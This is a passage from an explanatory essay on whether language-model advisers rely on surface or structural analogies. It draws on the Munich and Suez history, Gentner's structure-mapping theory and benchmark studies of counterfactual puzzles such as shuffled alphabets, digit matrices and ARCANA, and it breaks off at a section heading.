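# Do language model advisers reason from surface analogies in high-stakes advice?

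## Surface and structural analogy, and why advisers rely on comparison

An analogy applies knowledge of a case people already understand, the source, to one they are trying to understand, the target. Ministers, generals and fund managers constantly reason this way, usually with a past event as the source. Some of them now consult adviser models, which are language models asked to recommend or inform a decision. The quality of this advice depends partly on which similarities the model relies on. Two cases have surface similarity when they share names, objects, setting or wording. They have structural similarity when their parts relate to one another in the same way, above all in what causes what. Two cases can have a lot of one kind of similarity and little of the other.

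### The Munich analogy

In September 1938, Britain and France agreed at Munich to let Germany take the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. Hitler's troops occupied Prague six months after the agreement, and Europe was at war within a year of it. Politicians concluded that concessions to a dictator lead to further demands.

In 1956 the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, applied the lesson to Egypt, whose president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had just nationalised the Suez Canal. Eden wrote to President Eisenhower to seek American support for military action. *Parallels, prescience and the past* (Mumford, 2015) quotes the letter, in which Eden argued that Hitler had built up his position through a series of planned moves that Western Europe tolerated, and that nationalising the canal was "the opening gambit in a planned campaign" to push the West out of the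 Arab countries. The similarities in this comparison are of quite different kinds.

| Germany in the 1930s | Egypt in 1956 | Kind of likeness |
|---|---|---|
| An authoritarian ruler defies Britain and France | An authoritarian ruler defies Britain and France | Surface |
| A sudden, one-sided act: troops enter the Rhineland | A sudden, one-sided act: the state takes over the canal | Surface |
| The act is one step in a plan of expansion | Eden asserted this | Structural |
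| Toleration of one step makes the next more likely | Eden asserted this too | Structural |

Only the lower half of the table supports going to war. If tolerating the seizure would not have led to further seizures, then Nasser's resemblance to Hitler was no reason to fight. Eden anticipated this objection, but used the analogy to rule out waiting for the evidence that could have tested it. He wrote that Eisenhower might prefer to wait until Nasser's intentions were clear, but that this argument had prevailed in 1936.

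Critics cited Munich again in 2025, when Donald Trump proposed that Ukraine give up territory for peace. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* (2025), an Australian commentary, pointed out that this comparison assumes that the factors which decided events in 1938 are at work today and that the differences do not matter. Nazi Germany, unlike Russia today, had no nuclear weapons, and this difference is causal because a nuclear arsenal changes the risks of standing firm. The critics may still be right, as the commentary grants, but their causal claim is much harder to defend than the remark that Ukraine looks like another Munich.

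### Structure-mapping theory

The standard account of what carries over in an analogy comes from the psychologist Dedre Gentner. Her paper *Structure-Mapping* (1983) starts by showing, with an arithmetic example, that the quality of an analogy doesn't depend on the number of shared features. "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", even though 3 is more like 2 than like 200, because only the relation "twice as great as" matters.

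Gentner therefore sorted knowledge about a case by its logical form. An attribute describes one object, as in YELLOW(sun). A relation links two or more, as in REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun). A higher-order relation takes whole statements as its terms, and CAUSE is the usual example: one state of affairs causes another. Write b₁, b₂ and so on for the objects of the source and t₁, t₂ for their counterparts in the target. Then the rules are:

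- Drop attributes: A(b₁) gives no reason to expect A(t₁).
- Try to keep relations: R(b₁, b₂) suggests R(t₁, t₂).
- Prefer relations that belong to a connected system: if R′ links R₁(b₁, b₂) to R₂(b₂, b₃), carry the whole assembly across.

Gentner named the last rule the systematicity principle, and it largely determines which relations people carry over in an analogy. When the atom is compared to the solar system, for example, the sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet. Both are relations between the same two objects, yet people carry over the difference in mass and not the difference in temperature. They do this because mass is connected to attraction, distance and orbit. If the planet were the heavier body, the sun would have to revolve around it. Temperature is not part of that system, so changing it would not affect the other relations.

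In the same notation, the Munich lesson is roughly CAUSE[TOLERATE(powers, seizure), ATTEMPT(ruler, next seizure)]. Wearing a uniform is an attribute of the ruler, so under the theory it should be dropped.

The scheme also distinguishes kinds of comparison. Another star with planets shares both attributes and relations with our solar system, which Gentner called literal similarity. The atom shares only relations with the solar system, which makes the comparison an analogy. A sunflower shares only attributes with the sun, which Gentner called "mere appearance". These kinds lie on a continuum, and most historical comparisons fall somewhere in the middle.

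The rules have two limits that matter for policy advice. First, they depend on the form of the knowledge and not on its truth, so they identify only what an analogy suggests. Gentner noted that whether the suggestion holds in the target is a separate question, and even a well-connected analogy can be false. Second, the rules give preference to connected systems of any sort, causal or not. Causal knowledge is usually selected because it tends to be the most deeply connected, but the psychologist Keith Holyoak proposed a different emphasis, defining analogy as similarity with respect to a goal. That seems a sensible amendment for somebody deciding whether to send troops, because the relations to check are those that affect the outcome of the decision.

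### Retrieval, mapping and matching

Reasoning by analogy involves several tasks, and someone can be good at one and bad at another. Retrieval means recalling possible sources or finding them by search. Mapping means working out which parts of the source correspond to which parts of the target. Matching means choosing the retrieved source whose structure best fits the target, or rejecting them all. In the encyclopedia article *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) calls this last stage evaluation and says it should include checking that the correspondences are consistent, that the inferences do not contradict known facts about the target, and that they bear on the goal. In practice the tasks overlap, and Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025) stress in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* that people do not perform them in a fixed order.

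Suez is another example of the difference. Eden recalled the 1930s, which is unsurprising, since he had been foreign secretary in 1936. A wider search might also have turned up Mexico, which took over its foreign-owned oil industry in 1938, the year of the Munich agreement, and later paid compensation.

An adviser who maps the German case onto Egypt puts Nasser in Hitler's place and the canal in the Rhineland's, and so expects further seizures. Mapping the Mexican case instead puts the canal company in the place of the oil companies, which leads the adviser to expect a long quarrel about money. Both mappings are coherent, so which case matches better depends on facts about Egypt, such as whether Nasser wanted the canal for its revenue or because an unpunished seizure would make the next one easier. An adviser might also decide that neither case fits, because a canal, unlike an oil field,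 is a route on which other countries' trade depends.

Language models have to do the same jobs with a different memory. Petersen and colleagues write that a model's possible sources come from its training data and sometimes from a database it can query. Munich presumably appears in the training data far more often than the Mexican oil dispute, so there is some reason to worry about which one a model retrieves first.

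### How well people do it

Human performance provides a standard for judging a model's. The classic experiments, reported in *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980), asked people to solve an old puzzle. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

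The source was a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road will go off under a large force but not a small one, so the general splits the army into small groups and sends them down different roads to arrive together. The fortress corresponds to the tumour, the army to the rays, and the small groups to weak rays. This is a far analogy because the two problems share the same structure but almost no surface features.

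The story helped students a great deal when the experimenters told them it might. In one experiment, 76% of those who had read it proposed converging rays, compared with 8% of those who had read no story. Another group read about a general who also divided an army, in a similar setting, but to solve a problem less like the doctor's, and 49% of them proposed converging rays. The setting and solution were nearly the same in both stories, so the closer match between the problems made a difference of 27 percentage points.

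Few students solved the problem without a hint. In a further experiment, students memorised the fortress story and two unrelated ones, supposedly for a memory test, and then received the tumour problem. Of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might be useful, 11 solved it (92%). Of the 15 who were not told, 3 solved it (20%), and Gick and Holyoak suspected that only one of those had noticed the connection. Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well, but most students without the hint did not retrieve it when working on the tumour problem.

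Dropping the unrelated stories helped somewhat, with 43% of people finding the solution unprompted and 76% finding it eventually. Even people who read the fortress story partway through the tumour problem mostly failed to connect the two.

A less famous result from the same series is relevant to bad advice. When students were asked to solve the general's problem themselves, many suggested sending small groups of soldiers one after another down a single road. Of those, 42% went on to suggest spreading the rays over time, compared with 14% of the other students. The 42% had carried over a solution that does not work for the tumour problem, because the healthy tissue receives the same total dose as the tumour.

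The exact percentages deserve little weight because the groups were small and there was only one target problem. But Bauernschmidt replicated the effect of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, and researchers have since adapted the design to business problems. Gick and Holyoak's 1983 follow-up suggested comparing two cases with the same structure as a partial remedy, because the comparison makes that structure easier to see and reuse.

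People mostly retrieve cases that look like the target. Reviewing the early studies, Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) noted that people transfer a solution unprompted much less often when source and target come from different domains and look dissimilar. Critics replied that memorising stories in a laboratory is unlike real life, and that people produce plenty of structural analogies when they want to win an argument. But those people may have been inventing the analogies rather than remembering them. To find out, Trench and Minervino used popular films that participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, and asked them to argue a case by analogy. Gentner reports that 70% used the relevant film when the new situation resembled it on the surface, and 30% when only the structure matched. Thirty per cent is still a substantial share, and experts do better than novices within their own field.

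### Leaders and the first comparison that comes to mind

Historians had reached a similar view of governments by another route. In *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973) the historian Ernest May concluded that makers of foreign policy "ordinarily use history badly", in a phrase that History News Network's *History and Military Policy* quotes. May's diagnosis was that they take the first comparison that comes to mind and do not test whether it applies. With the political scientist Richard Neustadt, May later graded analogies by their allure. The top grade was "irresistible", and the example, copied out in a page of reading notes called *ALLURING_ANALOGS* (2015), was the North Korean invasion of 1950, when everyone in Washington saw the 1930s happening again and agreed about what followed. (Their remedy, as War on the Rocks describes it, included listing the likenesses and differences whenever an analogy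 came up.)

Structural similarity has little to do with which comparison comes to mind first. In Mumford's summary, the political scientist Robert Jervis pointed to events that leaders lived through themselves, events that marked their generation when it was young, and the last war. *The Role of Analogies in Crisis Decision Making* describes analogies as a way to cut short the search for information. This makes them more attractive under the time pressure of a crisis, but it is also how people come to overlook differences.

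Retrieving the same source does not guarantee the same advice, either. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, several members of the Bush administration had Vietnam in mind, but each mapped a different part of that war. In the accounts Mumford collects, Bush feared losing the public, Colin Powell feared fighting without a strategic plan, and Donald Rumsfeld wanted no pauses in the bombing.

Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) examined whether historical analogies affect decisions or are only rhetoric. It traced how American officials used Korea, Munich and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in their 1965 decisions to escalate in Vietnam. Khong argued that analogies helped officials decide by shaping how they understood the situation and what they expected each option to bring. Korea was especially important in this account. It supported intervention, because American troops had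 saved South Korea, but also restraint, because China had entered that war when those troops approached its border.

Some doubt that analogies shape decisions this much. Mumford thinks politicians have increasingly chosen them for ideological reasons, to justify what they already want. Case histories cannot fully settle the question, because we cannot know what policymakers would have decided in 1965 without the Korean analogy, and because writers on the misuse of history tend to choose disasters. In a more successful case, Kennedy handled the Cuban missile crisis with Barbara Tuchman's history of the outbreak of the First World War in mind, though The Strategist calls study of that depth exceptional.

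The effect of analogies on an audience is easier to measure. In *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) ran three survey experiments with 4,444 Americans. Participants read about an imaginary crisis, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2030, and the president's response. Some also read a historical analogy the president used to justify the response, which was Munich in the Taiwan scenario. Compared with no justification, the analogy raised the share who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points on average. It raised favourable views of the president's qualities, such as competence and knowledge of history, by 14.2 points.

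In the one experiment that compared justifications, analogies were more effective than an appeal to gut feeling and about as effective as an appeal to expert advice. Comparisons of a crisis over Iran with the Vietnam and Philippine wars had no significant effect. Blair and colleagues think this was probably because the comparisons were arguments against an invasion, not for the limited strike the president had chosen. The experiments did not vary how well an analogy fitted its target, so they don't show whether people discount poor ones. But they give a reason for care with adviser models, because if a historical parallel makes a president look competent, it may well do the same for a model.

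### When looks are a good guide

Relying on surface cues is often reasonable. Gentner points out, in partial defence of human retrieval, that in ordinary life a surface match often comes with a useful structural match. An animal that looks like a dog will probably behave like one, and a bank with fleeing depositors and a falling share price probably has the same problem as the last bank of that description. Checking the causes in every remembered case would take too long, so it makes sense to search by appearance, which is quick, and look at the causes afterwards. Resemblance also helps with mapping, since people find correspondences more easily when the corresponding objects are alike.

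The policy works less well for high-stakes advice, mainly because of the cases themselves. Wars and financial panics are rare, so advisers have few past cases to show them which resemblances are reliable. Conditions also change between cases, as when nuclear weapons changed the risks of confronting a great power. And the most famous cases can be compared with almost anything. Advisers will therefore more often meet a distractor, a case that resembles the target on the surface but differs in structure, and they err if they rely on the resemblance without checking the structure.

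### What a model would have to do

Surface and structural similarity usually occur together, so a model's good answers on ordinary cases don't show which one it follows. Testing this requires cases where the two differ. Suppose a model recommends standing firm in a territorial dispute. If researchers change the names, dates and region but keep the causal relations, a model that reasons from structure should give the same advice. Some names carry causal information, however. "Russia" implies a nuclear arsenal, so a version without the name has to mention the arsenal. A second test restores the names and changes one causal link, so that the ruler claiming the province will now demand nothing beyond it. The advice should then change in the direction the new fact implies. Both tests are necessary, because a model that always recommends standing firm would pass the first without any reasoning.

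The model should also prefer a structurally apt source to a more familiar-looking distractor, and when every available precedent is a distractor it should say that none fits. A model that fails to mention the right precedent may be unable to use it, or may not have retrieved it. Asking once without the source and once with it helps distinguish the two. In Gick and Holyoak's experiment, 20% of people succeeded unprompted and 92% succeeded when prompted, so human performance is a low bar for the first test and quite a high one for the second.

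A well-written explanation is weak evidence of how a model arrived at its advice. The model can produce a fluent comparison with 1938 after choosing its advice for some other reason, as politicians sometimes do. A better test is whether the advice changes when the causes in the situation described are changed.

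## Puzzles with altered rules

Changing a single rule in a familiar puzzle is one way to separate surface from structure. The resulting counterfactual variant looks nearly the same as the original, but the familiar answer is now wrong. A solver who understands how the parts relate can adjust to the new rule, while one who relies on resemblance to old puzzles will tend to repeat the old answer. Researchers have argued since 2023 about how language models handle these variants. The argument began with puzzles about strings of letters, where it is easier to follow than in cases about war or money because people mostly agree on the right answer.

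### GPT-3 on tests made for people

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reported that GPT-3 solved several kinds of analogy puzzle about as well as college students, without any training on the tasks. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict text and then to follow instructions, but had not designed it to make analogies.

Some of the puzzles used letter strings, a format Douglas Hofstadter invented. For example, if a b c d becomes a b c e, most people say that i j k l becomes i j k m. Harder versions add differences between the source and the target, which the researchers call generalizations. The target may double each letter, run backwards or consist of numbers. GPT-3's odds of a right answer, meaning the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, were 1.76 times those of 57 students. Most of this advantage came from the puzzles with no generalization.

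Webb and colleagues modelled their new digit matrices on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard intelligence test, but used numbers in place of shapes. A simple one has the rows 2 5 6, then 5 6 2, then 6 2 and a blank. Every row contains the same three digits, so the blank is 5. On the matrices, GPT-3's odds of producing the right answer were 1.88 times those of 40 students, although the best student made no mistakes. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli, 2025), a replication with the same title as the original, confirmed the matrix result with Mixtral-8x7B, whose weights anyone can download.

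GPT-3 also tended to fail where people fail, and its accuracy correlated with the students' at 0.70 across the kinds of letter puzzle. Webb and colleagues took such patterns as a sign of something like human mapping. Critics soon offered a more mundane explanation: people write down fewer solutions to puzzles they find hard, so a model trained on their writing would have less to copy from.

### A reordered alphabet

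The critics, Hodel and West (2024), pointed out in *Response* that many web pages discuss letter-string puzzles, as Webb and colleagues had acknowledged during peer review, so GPT-3's training data might have included similar ones. To make puzzles that were very unlikely to have appeared in that data, Hodel and West shuffled all 26 letters into a new alphabet, which begins x y l k w b f z t n.

If x y l k becomes x y l w in this alphabet, the answer for b f z t depends on which rule the solver applies.

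| Answer | Rule behind it |
|---|---|
| b f z n | Move the last letter one place along the new alphabet |
| b f z u | Move the last letter one place along the ordinary alphabet |
| b f z w | Replace the last letter with w |

The first answer is the intended one, since w follows k and n follows t in the new alphabet. A solver gives the second when it finds this relation but applies it in the alphabet it already knows. Even that mistake requires some insight, because the change from k to w is a step forward only in the new alphabet. The third answer follows a valid but less abstract rule, and people sometimes give it.

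In some puzzles, Hodel and West also moved a letter two places instead of one, so that x y l k becomes x y l b. They did this so that a solver couldn't succeed just by continuing the sequence. They gave 18 puzzles to each of 121 students and 50 puzzles of each type to GPT-3. With both changes, GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six types. Its scores held up on the other two, which were removing a repeated letter and sorting letters into order. Neither requires the solver to produce a letter that isn't already in the puzzle.

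The students did about as well on the altered puzzles as on the originals, although Webb had predicted, after seeing GPT-3's failures, that people would also find the altered puzzles much harder. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found a similar fall in the models' scores in a first study, *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024).

### From lower accuracy to "pattern matching"

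It is tempting to conclude straight away that GPT-3 had been matching patterns all along. The argument for that has several steps, and some are stronger than others:

1. The variant calls for the same reasoning as the original.
2. The training data contained puzzles like the original, and few or none like the variant.
3. A solver that reasons will do about equally well on both, and a solver that matches new puzzles to remembered text will do worse on the variant.
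4. The model does worse on the variant.
5. So the model solved the original largely by matching.

Nobody disputes step 4, which is a measurement. Step 2 is likely true for the letter strings, but this is hard to prove because outsiders cannot search GPT-3's training data. It is much less likely to be true for the digit matrices, which Webb and colleagues wrote themselves.

Step 3 is too strict as it stands. People also reason better about familiar material, so a solver can lose some accuracy on altered puzzles and still be reasoning. A fall from a good score to almost nothing is harder to reconcile with reasoning. The wrong answers also help, because repeatedly answering "b f z u" reveals reliance on a familiar pattern, which a random mistake would not.

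The argument depends mostly on step 1. The evidence for that step is that people find the two versions about equally hard, which suggests that the variant needs no extra skill. But the variant might need an extra skill that people have and models lack, in which case a model could fail it for a reason unrelated to analogy.

### The reply about counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) argued in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the shuffled alphabet forces a solver to turn letters into positions. In the worked example, x y l k occupies positions 1 2 3 4 and changes to the letters at positions 1 2 3 5. The target b f z t occupies positions 6 7 8 9, so its last letter should change to the tenth letter, n. Language models of the time were known to be bad at counting items in a list.

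If counting was the obstacle, a model that gets help with counting should do better. Webb and colleagues therefore tested GPT-4, GPT-3's successor, with and without the ability to write and run short programs. GPT-4 did much worse than people without this ability, but when it could run code, it usually wrote a program to look up each letter's position, without being told to, and was about as accurate as the 196 human participants. If the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear by chance about half the time (P = 0.496).

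That does not show that GPT-4 and people were equally good. Webb and colleagues graded the answers by hand, so they used only 60 puzzles with steps of one place and 60 with steps of two. Their error counts imply that GPT-4 solved 40 of the first set and 30 of the second. With 60 puzzles, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, so GPT-4 could have been noticeably worse or better than people without the test detecting it.

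Webb and colleagues told the version of GPT-4 without code to give only the answer, while the version with code was free to write out its reasoning and typically did so at length. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the written steps rather than from better counting. Either explanation supports their main point, because a model that succeeds once it can write out its steps did not lack the ability altogether.

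Hodel and West had published their puzzles before the end of GPT-4's training data, so GPT-4 might have seen them in training. Webb and colleagues therefore made a second shuffled alphabet, and GPT-4 with code did about as well on it, which is good evidence against contamination. They also found that 23 of GPT-4's 50 errors (46%) followed a valid alternative rule, such as swapping the second and fourth letters where the intended rule was to sort them. In Lewis and Mitchell's first study, 39% of human errors followed such a rule.

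Other mistakes are harder to interpret. GPT-4 with code failed all 20 puzzles that asked it to repair a sequence with one wrong letter. It also failed 9 of the 10 that asked it to extend a sequence by a letter two places on. In those nine, it assumed the step was one and never used code to measure it. Webb and colleagues read this as more evidence that GPT-4 was limited by its ability to count. But the step is one in the familiar version of the puzzle, so a solver relying on familiarity would make the same mistake.

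### Lewis and Mitchell's larger study

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (November 2024), Lewis and Mitchell tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three of the original four kinds of puzzle. For the letter-string puzzles, they recruited 263 people. They made 28 alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and nine more from symbols such as punctuation marks. The table gives the share of correct answers, with ordinary and altered alphabets pooled.

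| Generalizations | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

On the plain puzzles, people's accuracy stayed fairly level across alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell as the alphabets got stranger, and fell most on symbols. The harder puzzles are weaker evidence against the models, because people also did badly on them with every alphabet.

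Lewis and Mitchell rejected the claim that these puzzles require counting, because getting from t to n only requires seeing which letter comes next in the list. They tested whether the models could do this by asking them for the letter after or before a given one. When the shuffling had moved the letters involved, GPT-4 named the next letter every time and the previous letter 97% of the time. GPT-3 named the next letter 82% of the time. GPT-4 could therefore find n, but it still got more than half of the plain puzzles wrong.

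This greatly weakens the counting explanation for puzzles with steps of one place. It weakens it less for steps of two, or for sorting, where the solver has to track several positions at once. A model may also be able to do each part of a task when asked separately but fail to combine them in a single answer without written working. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately used simple prompts and did not test models that write out their reasoning.

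Lewis and Mitchell also sorted samples of wrong answers by type. People's errors followed an alternative rule 39% of the time, compared with 22% for GPT-4 and 6% for GPT-3. Some of the models' other errors came from using the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the prompt, which hardly any people did. This b f z u mistake is the most direct sign of reliance on the familiar, but they did not report how common it was.

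#### Moving the blank

The digit matrices were the strongest part of the original case because they were new. Lewis and Mitchell created two variants and tested them on 301 participants. One variant replaced the digits with symbols. The other moved the blank from the bottom right corner to a random cell, so the rows of the earlier example might be 2 5 6, 5 _ 2 and 6 2 5.

| | Original | Symbols for digits | Blank moved |
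|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 70.4% | 77.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 79.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 79.2% | 47.7% |

Replacing the digits made almost no difference, which is evidence that the models had found relations that did not depend on particular numbers. Moving the blank lowered both models' scores by about 33 points but did not affect people's. Counting cannot explain the drop, since moving the blank adds no counting, and GPT-4 correctly identified the blank's position in all nine trials. A plausible explanation is that when the blank is in the last cell, the models can solve the puzzle by continuing the text, which is what they first learned to do. If so, they had learned a real regularity but could apply it only from left to right.

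#### Reordering and rewording stories

The third test used 18 sets of short stories by Gentner and colleagues. In one set, a mule finds some pears that look rotten, wants to taste them to check, cannot reach them and is disappointed. The solver then picks the better analogy from two stories about a girl and some records. In one, the girl suspects the records are bad, wants to buy them to find out, and cannot afford them. In the other, the girl wants the records, cannot afford them, and only then decides that they are probably boring. Both candidates have the same characters and objects, but only the first has the mule story's causal order.

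GPT-4 chose correctly in 18 of 18 cases when the right story came first and in 13 of 18 when it came second. The 245 people scored 78% in both orders. The order of the two stories doesn't affect how the events in each are connected, so GPT-4's lower score in the second order is a failure to rely on structure, though the difference is only five cases.

Lewis and Mitchell then noticed that the right story often matched the source sentence by sentence, which offers a shortcut. When they reworded the right stories to remove it, GPT-4 fell from 86% to 72%, and people fell from 78% to 70%. They did not claim that the two falls differ, given so few stories. People evidently used the shortcut as well. (Larger benchmarks of far story analogies show a wider gap between people and the models of that period.)

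### Where the dispute stands

Webb and colleagues kept their argument in the journal version of their reply, published in May 2025. They can still argue that low accuracy on a variant does not by itself show an inability to reason by analogy, that GPT-4 did far better on shuffled alphabets once it could write out its work and run code, and that the models could still solve the matrices when the symbols were new. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* has since looked inside small models for the mechanism behind solving letter puzzles, which may be a better way to settle what the models were doing.

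Their critics can argue that the original scores overstated what the models could do, because a student who gets 81% on a matrix test does not drop to 48% when the blank moves. This side of the argument is more useful to someone choosing an adviser, since real cases don't arrive in the standard format. The advice would have been wrong whether the model failed at analogy or at some skill that analogy depends on.

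Both sides, however, were arguing about models that are now several generations old.

### Reasoning models and longer matrices

Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before answering, which GPT-4 could do only within its reply. *I-RAVEN-X* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025) compares two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, with the older GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B. The puzzles are Raven's matrices written as numbers, with eight possible answers. The standard version has three panels in each row and small values. The altered version has ten panels in each row and values up to 1,000, so a rule such as "the last panel is the sum of the others" takes much longer to apply.

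| Model | Standard: puzzles solved | Standard: sums right | Altered: puzzles solved | Altered: sums right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 85.0% | 45.0% | 74.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 93.2% | 73.6% | 76.6% | 8.4% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 86.6% | 74.4% | 81.0% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.6% | 74.8% | 82.8% | 65.8% |

"Sums right" is the share of attributes with an addition or subtraction rule that the model got right. The older models almost completely failed to follow the rule when it grew longer, even though the researchers queried them 21 times per puzzle and combined the results. The reasoning models mostly still followed it, with a single query per puzzle. This partly supports Webb and colleagues, since the relation had not changed and models with room to work through the puzzle could follow much longer versions of it.

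A second experiment added irrelevant numbers and uncertainty to the puzzles. Adding ten random numbers to each panel lowered o3-mini's accuracy from 81.0% to 69.8% and R1's from 82.8% to 77.0%. Another condition gave each value as a spread of probabilities, for example 62% for 854 and the rest divided between 853 and 855. At the most uncertain setting, o3-mini scored 75.6% and R1 63.0%. With both changes, o3-mini scored 17.0% and R1 23.2%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

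The cause of this collapse is unclear. The models' accuracy on the sums stayed above 40%, so arithmetic was not the main problem. Camposampiero and colleagues suggest that the prompts became too complex or that the models could not keep many uncertain values consistent. They report no human scores for comparison. Still, governments in a crisis also receive irrelevant detail along with uncertain facts, and the models' results with either complication alone gave little indication of how they would perform with both.

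### ARCANA

Matrices test whether a model can extend a rule, but not whether it can recognise that a new problem resembles something quite different. For *ARCANA*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) wrote 200 puzzles that test this recognition. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and must apply the same change to a new grid. The change imitates something in the world, such as rings sliding onto a pole, a pulley or burning candles, so recognising it takes a far analogy from familiar objects to coloured squares.

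Some of the puzzles are close to counterfactual variants of one another. In one, blocks of ice turn to water if they touch hot water. In a second, the ice melts only where sunlight falls on it, and in a third, only where no sheet of glass blocks the light. All three involve melting ice, but the cause of the melting differs, so a solver who treats them alike will get at least two wrong.

Chen and colleagues assigned every puzzle to at least six students and collected 1,659 answers from 80 people. They also tested four models (GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Opus 4.5), with 12 attempts per puzzle. In half of the attempts, they added pictures of the grids and asked the model to name the real-world analogy. The table counts only answers with every square correct.

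| | Right on a single attempt | Right at least once in 12 | Named the right analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58.4% | | |
| GPT 5.2 | 17.0% | 48.3% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8.6% | 29.2% | 91.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.4% | 18.7% | 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.7% | 7.2% | 37.5% |

In their main comparison, Chen and colleagues compare a model's best result in 12 attempts with one attempt by a person, and GPT 5.2 is only 10 points behind. On single attempts, the gap is about 41 points. The ranking of the models is less reliable, because the researchers left each one at its default reasoning setting, and GPT 5.2 used more than three times as many tokens (units of text) per puzzle as Claude. All four models date from late 2025, and their makers have since replaced them.

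The last column gives some reason to doubt that the models fail because of far analogy itself. Gemini named the right analogy for 183 of the 200 puzzles but solved fewer than a third of them. It evidently recognised most of the situations but failed to work out or draw the consequences exactly. Recognition did seem decisive for some puzzles. Gemini always identified the pulleys and solved 67% of those puzzles, while GPT 5.2 never identified them and solved none. People who named the right analogy were also more likely to give the right answer, though the correlation was moderate (0.39).

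Gemini also mentioned gravity in its analogies for 59 of the 200 puzzles, compared with 13 for GPT 5.2 and 7 for people, sometimes when gravity was irrelevant. The Munich analogy has the same problem on a larger scale, because a source that loosely fits many cases also gets used in cases it doesn't fit.

A model can also reach the right answer using a wrong rule, and scores alone will not show this. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) addressed this problem on a related set of grid puzzles by having o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 state their rules, which the researchers graded by hand.

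#### ConceptSIR

Chen and colleagues also built a procedure, ConceptSIR, to make models consider more analogies before settling on one. It works in a loop:

1. Gemini 3 Pro suggests what the grids might represent, looking separately at colour, shape, movement and the whole picture.
2. It combines these suggestions or moves to related ideas, and keeps the three best.
3. GPT 5.2 writes a program for each idea, and the system runs the programs on the example grids.
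4. The models compare the results with the correct grids, revise the programs or the ideas behind them, and check whether the rule is one a person would find natural.

ConceptSIR solved 9 of 17 difficult puzzles in one run each, usually within two or three loops. This result is encouraging but hard to interpret, because Chen and colleagues picked puzzles on which the models had mostly failed, and a fresh attempt at such puzzles sometimes succeeds by luck. They also did not report how many the same models would solve with the same amount of computing but without the procedure. Their account of individual puzzles is more informative. On one about beads falling into a container, GPT 5.2 had succeeded once in 12 direct attempts, but once it had the right idea, it wrote two correct programs within three loops.

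### Mathematics, and advice that nobody can check

Models have since produced results they could not have copied from their training data, because nobody had found them before. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, thinks the proof introduces a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

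So language models can do more than repeat what they have read. There is some reason to expect their skill with altered rules to carry over to questions where nobody can check the answer. Writing a proof requires following definitions exactly as stated, even where they depart from ordinary usage, and the shuffled alphabet requires the same discipline. A model that has this discipline in mathematics may well apply it to a territorial dispute.

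The dispute differs from the letter puzzles, which print the new alphabet at the top with an instruction to use it. A minister has no such list of the rules that have changed since 1938, so an adviser model has to identify, without being told, that nuclear weapons alter the risks of standing firm. A model could be excellent at following altered rules but poor at spotting them.

Examples also constrain a puzzle more tightly than history constrains advice. Even so, on the ARCANA puzzle about candles, some of ConceptSIR's programs reproduced every example but failed on the new grid because they moved the candle down instead of shortening it. Several lessons fit the events at Munich in 1938 equally well, and we can't rerun those events to test them.

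The largest difference may be that a mathematician can check answers before relying on them. With a proof checker, a mathematician can let a model try thousands of times and discard the failures. GPT 5.2's results on ARCANA suggest how much this helps. It scored 48% with 12 attempts and an answer key, and 17% without. A minister who asks a model 12 times how to respond to a blockade gets 12 memos, but can't check them against the outcome until after the decision.

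## Stories in which the closest resemblance misleads

Letter strings and number grids have very few surface details that could mislead a solver. Historical cases have many more, including names, settings and characters, and researchers imitate this with short stories. The solver reads one story, called the query, and then picks the one with the same structure from several others. In the hardest version, a wrong option shares the query's characters or setting and the right answer doesn't, so a solver that relies on surface similarity will pick the wrong story.

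### Near and far stories in ARN

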